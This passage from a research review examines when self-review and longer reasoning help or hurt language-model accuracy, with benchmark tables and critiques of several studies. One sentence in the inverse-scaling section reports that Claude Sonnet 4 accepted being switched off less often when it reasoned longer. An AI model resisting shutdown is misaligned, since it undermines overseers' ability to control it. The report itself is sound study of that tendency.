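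|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, short answer | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
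| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

("Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro on SAT, BBEH and Codenames. Google withdrew that version during the study, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the rest.)

With results pooled across models, review produced a statistically significant gain on every benchmark. Individually, all five models gained significantly on SAT and short-answer BBEH, but only DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite did on HLE.

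Claude Haiku lost points on Codenames, where it replaced 98.7% of its clues. Mistral never changed a Wordle guess in review, but its score still fell. Revision can't have caused that drop, so some of the smaller differences in the table are probably variation between runs.

On SAT, review changed at most 2.1% of all items from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH and HLE. Stav and colleagues suggest the reason is that SAT answers are easy to check. But these percentages are hard to compare, because a model that starts with few right answers has few that review can make wrong. The break-even baseline, the initial accuracy above which review does harm, gives a fairer comparison. The table shows it in per cent, calculated from the published outcomes.

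| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 89 | 39 | 25 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 37 | 34 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99 | 76 | 58 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 99 | 49 | 54 | 26 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 | 95 | 88 | 37 |

The advantage of SAT is even clearer here. Four of the five models would gain from a review even if they started at 98%.

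The gains on the other benchmarks depend much more on low baselines. Mistral gained 8.6 points on short-answer BBEH, but with the same correction and corruption rates it would have lost about 16 points if its baseline had been 80.3%, as ChatGPT's was on HotpotQA. On HLE, Claude Haiku changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained 2.5 points, because it started with only 11% right. All five break-even baselines on HLE are within 10 points of the model's actual baseline, as expected if the review mostly produced a fresh answer.

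### The 23 sub-tasks

Stav and colleagues also looked for predictors within BBEH, which has 23 sub-tasks. They had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, score each sub-task from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it requires. The table shows some of the averaged scores, with the average change in accuracy across the five tested models.

| Sub-task | Reasoning | Verifiability | Change in points |
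|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | 97 | 36 | +16.2 |
| Web of lies | 89 | 62 | +13.4 |
| Object counting | 34 | 70 | +10.1 |
| Word sorting | 46 | 74 | +7.9 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 94 | 50 | +6.1 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 66 | 83 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 90 | 32 | −2.1 |
| Sports questions | 33 | 17 | −2.5 |
| Sarcasm | 22 | 18 | −3.4 |
| Movie recommendation | 12 | 8 | −4.3 |

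In a zebra puzzle, the model uses a list of clues to work out which person lives in which house, owns which pet and so on. In web of lies, it works out who is telling the truth from what people say about each other. Both tasks take many steps, and reflection helped a lot on both, as it did on multi-step arithmetic. The number of steps alone therefore can't explain why reflection hurt performance on HotpotQA.

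The researchers measured the relationship with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with average gain was 0.65 for verifiability (95% confidence interval about 0.3 to 0.85) and 0.54 for reasoning (about 0.15 to 0.8). With only 23 sub-tasks, these intervals are too wide to establish which is the better predictor.

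The correlations were mostly weaker for individual models. Verifiability was a significant predictor for three of the five models and reasoning for two. Neither was significant for Mistral. Averaging across models removes some of the noise, so the averaged correlations overstate how well the scores would predict the effect on any one model.

The correlations also depend heavily on five sub-tasks that scored below 35 on both features: the last three in the table, plus a test on cartoon captions and one on causal understanding. Without them, the correlations calculated from the published figures fall to about 0.3 for verifiability and 0.15 for reasoning. Removing the lowest scores should weaken the correlations somewhat, but Stav and colleagues also see no clear trend among the remaining sub-tasks. The safest conclusion is that a review rarely helps when a task needs little reasoning and its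 answers are hard to check.

Geometric shapes, where the model identifies a shape from drawing commands, has almost the same scores as zebra puzzles but shows a loss of 2.1 points. If the sub-tasks are of similar size, each has about 40 questions, or 200 answers across the five models. About one grade in six changed on BBEH, so the standard error of each sub-task's average is about 3 points. The loss on geometric shapes may therefore be chance, but the 18-point gap between the two sub-tasks is much larger than the standard error.

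The scores come from models, which Stav and colleagues acknowledge may have their own preferences. The two judges agreed closely, with correlations of 0.97 for reasoning and 0.86 for verifiability, but they could be making the same mistakes. Zebra puzzles scored only 36 for verifiability, although a completed grid is easy to check against the clues. The judges may have rated an answer that gives only one entry from the grid, which would be much harder to check.

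### Checkable tasks where review failed

Self-critique does not always help, even when answers are easy to check. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested it on planning problems, the Game of 24 and graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. The model's errors in checking and critique could lower its performance below that of its first guess.

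In graph colouring, the critiques listed connections that didn't exist and often missed the rule the answer had broken. In the Game of 24, the researchers gave the model equations that all equalled 24. It calculated the result as 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still rejected the answer.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) notes that graph colouring is NP-complete, as SAT is. A proposed solution is quick to check, but there is no known fast method for finding one in every case. That paper describes experiments with GPT-4, while Stav and colleagues used much newer models and told them to check each clause in turn. Either difference could explain why results on SAT improved.

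Models may also be worse at some kinds of checking than others. *CriticBench* (2024) found that models were weaker at critiquing than at answering on algorithmic tasks that depend on details, and stronger at critiquing on mathematics and programming. Yet object counting and word sorting, which also depend on details, were among the sub-tasks that gained most in 2026.

Whether an answer can be verified therefore depends partly on the model, as Song and colleagues' Sudoku results also suggest. For factual questions, it depends on how well the training data covered the facts. Davidson and colleagues think this dependence, rather than a general inability to check facts, explains why Song and colleagues found no benefit on trivia.

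### Does a low baseline predict gains?

Stav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between a sub-task's baseline accuracy and its average gain. Li and colleagues found that reflection did more harm where the first answers were more reliable.

In *MatSciBench*, Junkai Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) report a pattern like the one on HotpotQA. They tested five models without built-in reasoning on 1,025 text-only problems from materials science textbooks. The models reasoned step by step, looked for problems in their answers and revised them. Across the five models, review made 342 answers worse and 233 better, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points. The loss was 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones.

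The overall loss is far too large to be due to chance, but the trend across grades is less certain. If the text-only questions have the same mix of grades as the full set, the gap between easy and hard questions is only about 1.1 standard errors. "Hard" here also means that six models wrote long answers to the question, and four of them were among the five tested.

False criticism, in which models reported a problem in a right answer and then changed it, caused 69.6% of the harmful changes. Rounding and precision accounted for another 8.7%. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking these answers takes nearly as much knowledge as finding them. One problem is to calculate how strong a steel must be for use in a spring, given how much energy it has to absorb. A model needs the same formula to check the answer, 926 megapascals, as to calculate it.

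These findings can all be true because Stav and colleagues compared different tasks, while the other two studies compared questions within a single task. Harder questions within a task leave fewer right answers to spoil. Across tasks, the correction and corruption rates can differ enough to hide the effect of the baseline. In an invented example, task A is easy to check, so review corrects 50% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. Task B is hard to check, and both rates are 10%.

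| Questions | Baseline | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Task A, harder half | 60% | +18.8 |
| Task A, easier half | 80% | +8.4 |
| Task B, harder half | 40% | +2.0 |
| Task B, easier half | 60% | −2.0 |

Within each task, the half with the lower baseline gains more from review. But task A as a whole has a higher baseline than task B (70% versus 50%) and gains 13.6 points, while task B gains nothing. Anyone who compared only the totals would conclude that a high baseline helps.

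The correlation of 0.05 is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval is about −0.4 to 0.45, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. A very low baseline can also mean that a task is too hard for the model to correct its mistakes. CriticBench found that correction on mathematics improved only once a model could solve more than 41% of the problems directly. If gains are largest at intermediate baselines, a rank correlation could miss the relationship entirely.

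Tie and colleagues compare results across seven datasets. The table orders the datasets by baseline and shows the average change across models for three forms of review and for chain-of-thought prompting, which involves no review.

| Dataset | Baseline | Chain of thought | RCI | CoVe | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6 | −2.0 | +1.4 | +18.9 | +22.1 |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 61.2 | −1.0 | +5.9 | +9.9 | +8.2 |
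| HumanEval (programming) | 72.7 | −12.6 | −5.3 | +4.3 | – |
| MATH (mathematics) | 75.1 | −2.5 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +6.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0 | −1.9 | −3.7 | −1.4 | +1.1 |
| HotpotQA | 80.8 | +2.5 | −1.1 | +2.3 | +4.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | +5.5 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +5.3 |

The largest gains came at the lowest baseline, but the GPQA baselines are suspiciously low. Random guessing would score 25% on its four-option questions, yet without review GPT-4o scored only 22.5% and Qwen2.5-7B only 7.5%. Many first answers may have been in the wrong format, which a review could have fixed without correcting any scientific errors.

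The last three datasets are more informative because their baselines are fairly similar. CommonsenseQA did worst with all three forms of review, while GSM8K did best despite its baseline being the highest. This fits the BBEH results, because school mathematics requires more reasoning and is easier to check than a choice between plausible everyday answers.

### Whether the first answer included reasoning

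Another explanation for the GSM8K gain is that the models wrote out more reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting alone raised accuracy by 5.5 points, about as much as CoVe or Self-Refine did. If the first prompt discourages reasoning and the review prompt allows it, a gain that comes from reasoning will appear to come from reviewing.

This problem affects most of the BBEH results. In the first prompt, Stav and colleagues told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine" or its multiple-choice equivalent. They told it that it could think step by step only in the revision prompt. They checked that the later prompts added no information about the task, but being allowed to reason step by step is also an advantage, especially on puzzles like the zebra puzzle. A fair control would have asked the question again, allowing the same reasoning but without a critique. On HLE, where the first prompt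 already included an instruction to reason step by step, the gains were between 1.2 and 7 points.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on four kinds of task. They used a single review prompt, which asked the model to restate its answer "by thinking step by step". Their results depended partly on what the first prompt had asked for.

| Task | First prompt | Effect of one review |
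|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Asked for the answer, without mentioning reasoning | All ten models gained |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Allowed only the word "positive" or "negative" | Most models gained a little |
| Writing database queries | Asked for reasoning before the query | Mixed, with several losses |
| Translation | Allowed only the translation | Claude models mostly gained, most Amazon models lost |

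After review, accuracy on 100 mathematics problems rose from 22% to 71% for Amazon's small Nova Micro model and from 74% to 86% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Butler and colleagues tracked individual answers for Nova Micro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that no right answer became wrong in three rounds of review. That would be remarkable if the prompt had asked the models to search for faults, but it is less surprising because the prompt only asked them to work through the problem.

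The materials science test also fits this explanation, because its models reasoned step by step from the start and four of the five lost accuracy after reviewing their answers. But HotpotQA doesn't fit, because ChatGPT's accuracy fell there even though it could reason only in the critique.

SAT is also harder to explain this way, since the first prompt asked the model to analyse the formula. The review prompt gave more detailed instructions for checking, which may have contributed, but using them to check a finished answer is still review.

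### Open-ended tasks with clear rules

Some tasks have clear rules but no single right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to supply new trick questions for a psychological test. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each new question needed one right answer and a tempting wrong one, and could not come from the published tests.

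Only 23% of the first questions met the rules, and the share rose to 44% after the models reflected on their failures and tried again. However, a panel of three of the eight models had graded all the questions, and only those that failed went back for another attempt. The models therefore had external feedback, and no valid question could become invalid. The gain doesn't measure how often an ordinary review would spoil good work.

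The gain depended on how open the task was. When the models had to invent questions, the share of valid ones rose from 17% to 28%, so the second attempt fixed about 13% of the failures. When they could look for existing trick questions that weren't in the published tests, the share rose from 29% to 60%, and the second attempt fixed about 44%. Both versions had explicit rules, so explicit rules alone don't make answers easy to correct.

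When a second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as the first 85% of the time, compared with about 75% expected by chance. Retrying without any advice worked about as well as retrying with two of the three kinds of self-written advice. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came mostly from having another chance.

In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads after wrongly reasoning that it was not in the published tests. On the second attempt, it chose the same riddle for the same reason. The rule against copying is simple, but to check whether it has followed the rule, the model has to remember correctly what the tests contain. In that respect, the task is closer to factual recall than to SAT.

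### Applying the predictors to HotpotQA and TruthfulQA

ChatGPT did worse on HotpotQA after reviewing its answers, which fits most of these predictors. Its first answers were usually right, and a short answer such as "American" is hard to check without rereading the passages. Zebra puzzles need more steps, but the models in that study started with much lower accuracy on BBEH, and they can check a puzzle answer against each clue.

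The way the model reviews its answer can change which tasks benefit. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet used CoVe's checking questions, it corrected about half of its wrong answers on HotpotQA, compared with 36.0% on AQUA and 31.6% on GPQA. On all three, it changed between 6.7% and 8.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. HotpotQA therefore had the highest break-even baseline (the initial accuracy above which review lowers the score), even though the other two need at least as much reasoning. Specific questions may make a multi-hop answer easier to check by splitting it into separate facts.

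TruthfulQA fits the predictors less well. Its questions need little reasoning, and a model without sources can check its answers only against its own memory. The BBEH sub-tasks with those features gained almost nothing or lost accuracy, yet ChatGPT gained 6 points on TruthfulQA. Its lower starting score could explain some of that gain, but the starting score is unreliable. This mismatch is another reason to suspect that reflection changed the wording of ChatGPT's answers more than their accuracy.

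## Reflection inside reasoning models and overthinking

The models in the 2024 study reviewed their answers only when prompted. Developers train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Models trained this way often review their work unprompted. They reach an answer, write something like "Wait, let me double-check", and go over the problem again before replying.

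A separate reflection prompt then adds a second review. If the built-in review raised the baseline accuracy by fixing the easier errors, the second review has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that it could make wrong.

### Reviews after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the built-in review in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They collected 3,427 chains of reasoning from each model and had another model mark every line that stated an answer. People judged 94% of a sample of these marks to be correct. The study counted everything after the first stated answer as reflection.

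More than 90% of the reviews left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reviews corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

These shares make the reviews look less useful than they are, because when most first answers are right, even a perfect review would mostly confirm them. The share of errors the reviews removed is a fairer measure, and an experiment with Qwen3-8B gives a rough idea of it. Kang and colleagues used a small model to spot the first stated answer and cut the reasoning off there.

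| Dataset | Full reasoning | Stopped at first answer | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 23.2% |
| AMC | 93.0 | 90.0 | 36.5% |
| Math500 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 49.4% |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2 | 76.9 | 28.4% |
| Average | 84.7 | 80.9 | 29.9% |

Stopping early raised the average error rate from 15.3% to 19.1%, so the later reasoning had removed about a fifth of the errors. On Math500, it had removed more than half. The researchers cut the reasoning themselves, which is good evidence that the later reasoning caused the gain. The gain may be overstated, since the small model could mistake an intermediate result for an answer and stop too soon.

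The gain also makes a separate review harder to justify. At 80.9% accuracy, a review helps if its correction rate is more than 4.2 times its corruption rate. At 84.7%, the ratio has to be more than 5.5.

Kehan Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* (short for "forest of errors"), reach a more negative conclusion. They compared the first solution in each reasoning chain with the later ones, for five models on AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions. In all ten combinations of model and question set, later solutions turned right answers wrong more often than they turned wrong answers right, and they corrected only 1–8% of wrong first solutions.

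The two studies conflict for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. If its final accuracy was 70.8%, as in the table above, the percentages in *FoE* imply that later solutions lowered it by about 3 points. The stopping experiment suggests that they raised it by almost 6. The studies may differ because a model can write a bad later solution and then not use it as its final answer. The stopping experiment better reflects the accuracy a user would get, because it compares the model's final answers.

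Kehan Jiang and colleagues inserted a message into Qwen3-8B's reasoning that signalled an early error. The model truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time when the message appeared during its first solution, but only about 5% of the time when it appeared during later ones. In those later solutions, it usually edited the text but kept the same faulty logic. Because the researchers chose when to insert the message, this is fairly direct evidence that an error gets harder to remove as the model builds more reasoning on it.

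### Shallow checks and richer ones

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 kinds, using a model for most of the labelling. When models checked their reasoning after giving an answer, they mostly repeated what they had already written and seldom looked for the cause of an error or changed their approach. In these checks, DeepSeek R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and made three right answers wrong.

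The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the reasoning just after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to explain why it had failed, consider what else it could have done, and adjust its strategy. The model then got 43 of the 62 right (about 69%).

This is a real intervention, but all 62 answers were known to be wrong, so it doesn't show how often the prompt would spoil right answers. Prompts that imply an error tend to spoil many. R1 was right on 87.0% of the AIME problems in this study. If the prompt fixed 69% of all R1's errors there, it would have to spoil fewer than about 10% of right answers to raise accuracy. On the easier MATH problems, where R1 was right 96.3% of the time, the limit would be about 2.7% at the same fix rate. A plain second attempt from the same point might also have fixed some of the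 62.

### The same reasoning with and without "wait"

Models may reflect more on hard problems, so comparing chains that have a lot of reflection with chains that have little can't show what reflection does. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, avoid this problem better than any other study here. They took about 13,400 points where a model had written "wait", "hmm" or a similar word, and continued the reasoning from each point both with the word kept and with the model prevented from using any of these words. They sampled eight continuations each way at every point and compared how often they reached the right answer.

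Suppose four of the eight continuations with "wait" are right, compared with three of the eight without it. The estimated effect at that point is +12.5 percentage points. The problem and the earlier reasoning are identical, so neither can explain the difference. The estimate is for the effect of the wording rather than self-checking, because a model that can't write "wait" may still check its work in other words.

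The eight models had up to 14 billion parameters. The smaller models expressed doubt about as readily as the larger ones but benefited less from it. Reflection mainly helped when the model was uncertain and could already reach the right answer from that point in its reasoning. It helped little when none of the sampled continuations reached the right answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers added prompts such as "Wait, is that correct?" to wrong chains of reasoning. These prompts helped modestly where the model had seemed unable to reach the answer. A hint that gave relevant facts without revealing the answer helped far more. A hint from an unrelated problem did little, so the relevant hint's benefit didn't come from the extra text alone.

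Lee and colleagues call the two situations execution bottlenecks and knowledge bottlenecks. They are hard to tell apart in practice. If a model has a 10% chance of success from some point, all eight samples will fail 43% of the time, and the point will be mistaken for a knowledge bottleneck. Knowledge bottlenecks were more common in science than in mathematics, which fits the weak results for closed-book recall.

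### Overthinking in mathematics

Overthinking is continued reasoning that doesn't improve accuracy or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for it by controlling how long two 32-billion-parameter models reasoned. Like Zhao and colleagues, they added "Wait" if a model tried to stop before its token limit. They forced it to answer once it reached the limit. The table shows accuracy on 60 AIME problems for both models, and on 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond for R1-32B.

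| Token limit | R1-32B, AIME | s1-32B, AIME | R1-32B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 | 41.4 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| 6,000 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 52.5 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 | 54.8 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 | 54.9 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 | 53.1 |

The best length depended on difficulty. On MATH-500, R1-32B did best with about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and about 7,500 on the hardest.

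Each model was tested on the same problems at every limit, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the curve. But much of the early rise probably occurs because low limits cut the reasoning short, as with the Gemini models' smallest budgets. Only the high limits, where the added "Wait" takes effect, resemble a reflection prompt.

The evidence for harm at the high end is weak. R1-32B's drop on AIME from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens is 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60. Some of the scores are also impossible if the model answered each problem once, as the paper describes. One score is 55.8%, but 33 right answers out of 60 give 55.0% and 34 give 56.7%.

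The counts of changed answers have a more serious problem. According to the paper, R1-32B changed 118 answers from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens. That would be a net gain of 80 right answers on a test of only 60 problems. The counts therefore can't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that harmful changes outnumber helpful ones beyond about 7,000 tokens.

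They also read 80 randomly chosen cases in which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake. In the other 10, the reasoning had become repetitive and unfocused.

One of the 54 cases is a counting problem. With 4,000 tokens, the model reached 220, which the paper gives as the right answer, by a standard argument. With 8,000 tokens, the reasoning went as follows:

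1. The model had 220 and decided to double-check it with another approach.
2. It wrote that it might have overcounted and went back to the boundary cases.
3. It lowered the count to 198, which means that it dropped 22 cases that belonged in the total.

The model changed its answer because it might have counted some cases twice. To justify the change, it needed to identify at least one such case, but the quoted reasoning doesn't include any.

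The example is hard to verify because the paper labels it problem 7 of AIME 2024 but doesn't print the problem, and neither of that year's two contests seems to have a problem 7 with the answer 220. The hand check also covers only harmful changes, and the same kind of second look may have come before many of the helpful ones.

To show that the added "Wait" was not the cause, Zhou and colleagues also let R1-32B stop on its own. Its accuracy was 71.9% on answers under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% on answers over 12,000. This is only a correlation, since models write more on harder problems. The scores are also suspiciously low, averaging about 55% over 560 problems. Of these, 500 are from MATH-500, where the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 97.4%.

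### Longer reasoning and distraction

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) deliberately built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

In the simplest family of tasks, the prompt lists two things, such as an apple and an orange, then gives irrelevant probabilities or snippets of Python code, and ends with the question of how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without extended reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with the mathematical distractions and 80% with the code. It kept returning to the irrelevant details and trying to use them.

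These distractions mostly did not affect OpenAI's o3, but it had trouble with questions that looked like famous puzzles. One question imitates the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, but asks only how many rooms there are. The wording is "in a room", so the answer is 1. In the controlled runs, o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractions, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

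In the second family of tasks, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned longer. Worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. In the third family, models solved zebra puzzles from BBEH. When they reasoned at length, they tended to test every possible arrangement and second-guess sound deductions.

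The researchers also asked safety-related questions, and the answers to most showed little or no trend as reasoning got longer. The clearest exception was Claude Sonnet 4. The share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%.

An important objection is that confusion may cause both the length and the errors. Suppose a model gets confused on 20% of its attempts at each question. Confused attempts are always longer than the others, and they are right 40% of the time, compared with 95% for the rest. If we sample five answers to each question and rank them by length, the shortest will be right about 95% of the time and the longest only about 58%, even though length itself does no harm.

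Gema and colleagues used this ranking in their "natural" set-up, so its results can't separate cause from correlation. In their "controlled" set-up, they requested different amounts of reasoning and compared average accuracy at each level. Every question appeared at every level, so confusion on particular attempts can't produce a trend by itself. The prompts changed more than length, though, because they used words such as "think harder" and "ultrathink", which may suggest to a model that an easy question is hard.

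Claude Opus 4 declined on the counting tasks in both set-ups, so longer reasoning, or the request for it, probably caused some of the decline. DeepSeek R1's sharpest fall, from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractions, appeared only in the natural set-up, where confusion could explain it. The decline on the zebra puzzles was also consistent only in the natural set-up. Stav and colleagues found that reviewing answers to these puzzles gave one of the largest gains in their study, which is another reason to doubt that extra reasoning generally harms performance on them.

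The counting tasks resemble open-book HotpotQA in one respect, because a review there also gives the model another chance to use irrelevant text.

### Training models to revise well

If built-in reviews are often shallow, developers could train models to do them better. An early example is SCoRe, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024. It used reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts by the same model and gave extra reward when the second attempt improved on the first, to discourage the model from simply repeating its first answer.

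Later results suggest that training on reviews can help without making the reviews better. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on chains of reasoning cut off after one to six stated answers, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Training on chains with six answers gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on chains with one, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The researchers suggest that the repeated reviews show the model several ways to solve each problem.

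They also varied the share of training chains that contained a successful correction, from none to all. This made almost no difference, and a wrong answer was followed by a right one only about 4–6% of the time in every case. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models. It improved first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but increased the contribution of later reviews by 0.3 points or less.

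One reason may be that standard reinforcement learning gives the whole chain a single score. If a model correctly counts 220 but then changes its answer to 198, training discourages the good counting along with the bad review. *Know When to Stop* (Chia-Hsuan Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called DASH to fix this. DASH splits the chain at each stated answer, rewards the stretches that lead to a right answer, and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. Confirming the same right answer earns less each time.

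DASH raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on four mathematics tests from 56.95% to 57.48% with one standard training method and from 58.13% to 59.45% with another. With the second method, however, the model's score on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. Two other models gained 1.5 and 4.1 points on average. These average gains are encouraging but mostly small.

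The DASH study also compared right and wrong chains of similar length. The wrong ones contained more repeated calculations and contradictions. Length alone can't explain the errors, but a hard problem could still cause both the contradictions and the wrong answer.

Training to revise may work better when the model has an explicit standard to meet. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) teaches models to critique and revise their answers according to stated principles. Its answers were preferred over those from a prompting-based version in 55–83% of comparisons, depending on the model, when both methods revised the answer. These preferences don't show whether factual accuracy improved.

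### When reflection speeds up a search

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) offers a theory of when reflection works better than simply trying again. It treats a solution as a series of steps and a review as an attempt to identify the step where a failed solution went wrong.

If a problem has 20 steps with two options at each, and a model picks the right option half the time, an independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If a review after each failure identifies the earliest wrong step, and the model never repeats that mistake, each failure permanently corrects one step, so the model needs at most 21 attempts.

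The theory is more forgiving than this example. A flagged step only becomes less likely:

new score = original score − η × number of times flagged

The score is the logarithm of the model's relative likelihood of taking the step, so each flag multiplies that likelihood by e^(−η). The review can sometimes miss the earliest error, as long as it finds it reasonably often. The number of attempts needed then grows polynomially with the number of steps and options, whereas the number of independent attempts needed can grow exponentially.

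The advantage disappears if the review finds errors only late in the solution. In a solution with n steps, if the review flags only steps in the second half until it has ruled all of those out, the chance of choosing the right first step doesn't improve for the first 2^(n/2) attempts. With 20 steps, that is about 1,000 attempts. The models that Tyen and colleagues tested in 2023 were weak at detecting errors early.

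Wolf and colleagues assume that the model reviews only failed attempts and stops once it has found a right solution. In practice, that requires an oracle label or a reliable check. The theory therefore describes how quickly a model can reach a right answer, but not whether it will keep that answer. It also predicts little benefit for short problems. A two-step question with two options at each step already has a one-in-four chance of success per attempt, so reflection can save little search. Many HotpotQA questions are about that short.

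The experiments used only small models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, most self-corrections on AIME 2025 barely changed the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot.

### A second review of a reasoning model

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* is one of the few studies that add a separate review step to recent reasoning models. Its main test has 709 questions, and in each one the model chooses which of four explanations best fits a given answer to a mathematics problem.

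| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.2 | 83.1 |

R1's gain is about four questions. Over ten runs, it scored 95.4% when it could see its first answer and 95.7% when it answered from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even when the researchers told R1 that its answer was wrong, it found the right one only 41.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a random guess among the other options.

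GPT-5.2's loss is nearly three times the standard error over its five runs, so it is probably real for this prompt. However, the prompt is unusual because it presents the model's first answer as another annotator's and asks the model to agree or disagree, which may encourage changes. GPT-5.2 also started surprisingly low, more than 12 points below GPT-5-mini, possibly because it ran with little or no built-in reasoning.

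When reasoning models review their answers, the net effect is often small, though o1-preview lost more when challenged with "Are you sure?". No one seems to have published a similar test of the leading models of late 2026, whose built-in reviews may well be better. Chen and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2 checked its own work more effectively than R1, an older model.

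## Deciding when to ask for reflection

A system built on a language model needs a policy for when the model should review its own answers. The three basic policies require different information.

| Policy | What the builder needs to know |
|---|---|
| Never revise | Nothing about reviews |
| Always revise | Whether reviews correct more answers than they corrupt, for this model, prompt and kind of question |
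| Revise when a gate says so | Which answers a review is likely to improve, judged before the review runs |

Zhang points out that a gate saves computation only if it decides from the first answer alone. A rule that chooses between the first answer and the revision has more information, but it saves no computation because the model has already done the review.

A gate doesn't have to be very accurate to turn a harmful review into a useful one. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a formula for its effect. If the gate sends a share w of the wrong answers and a share r of the right answers to review, then

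change in accuracy = (1 − p) × w × c − p × r × k

Here p is the baseline accuracy, and c and k are the correction and corruption rates among the reviewed answers. With a baseline of 80%, a correction rate of 25% and a corruption rate of 10%, reviewing every answer loses 3 points. A gate that sends 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones to review gains 1.8 points. The gate only has to select wrong answers 1.6 times as often as right ones to break even.

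### Disagreement between samples

Based on their HotpotQA results, Li and colleagues advise using reflection where response accuracy is low, if accuracy can be reliably estimated from outside tools or known answers. If difficulty ratings are available, they suggest that reflection may also be worth trying on hard questions with intermediate response accuracy.

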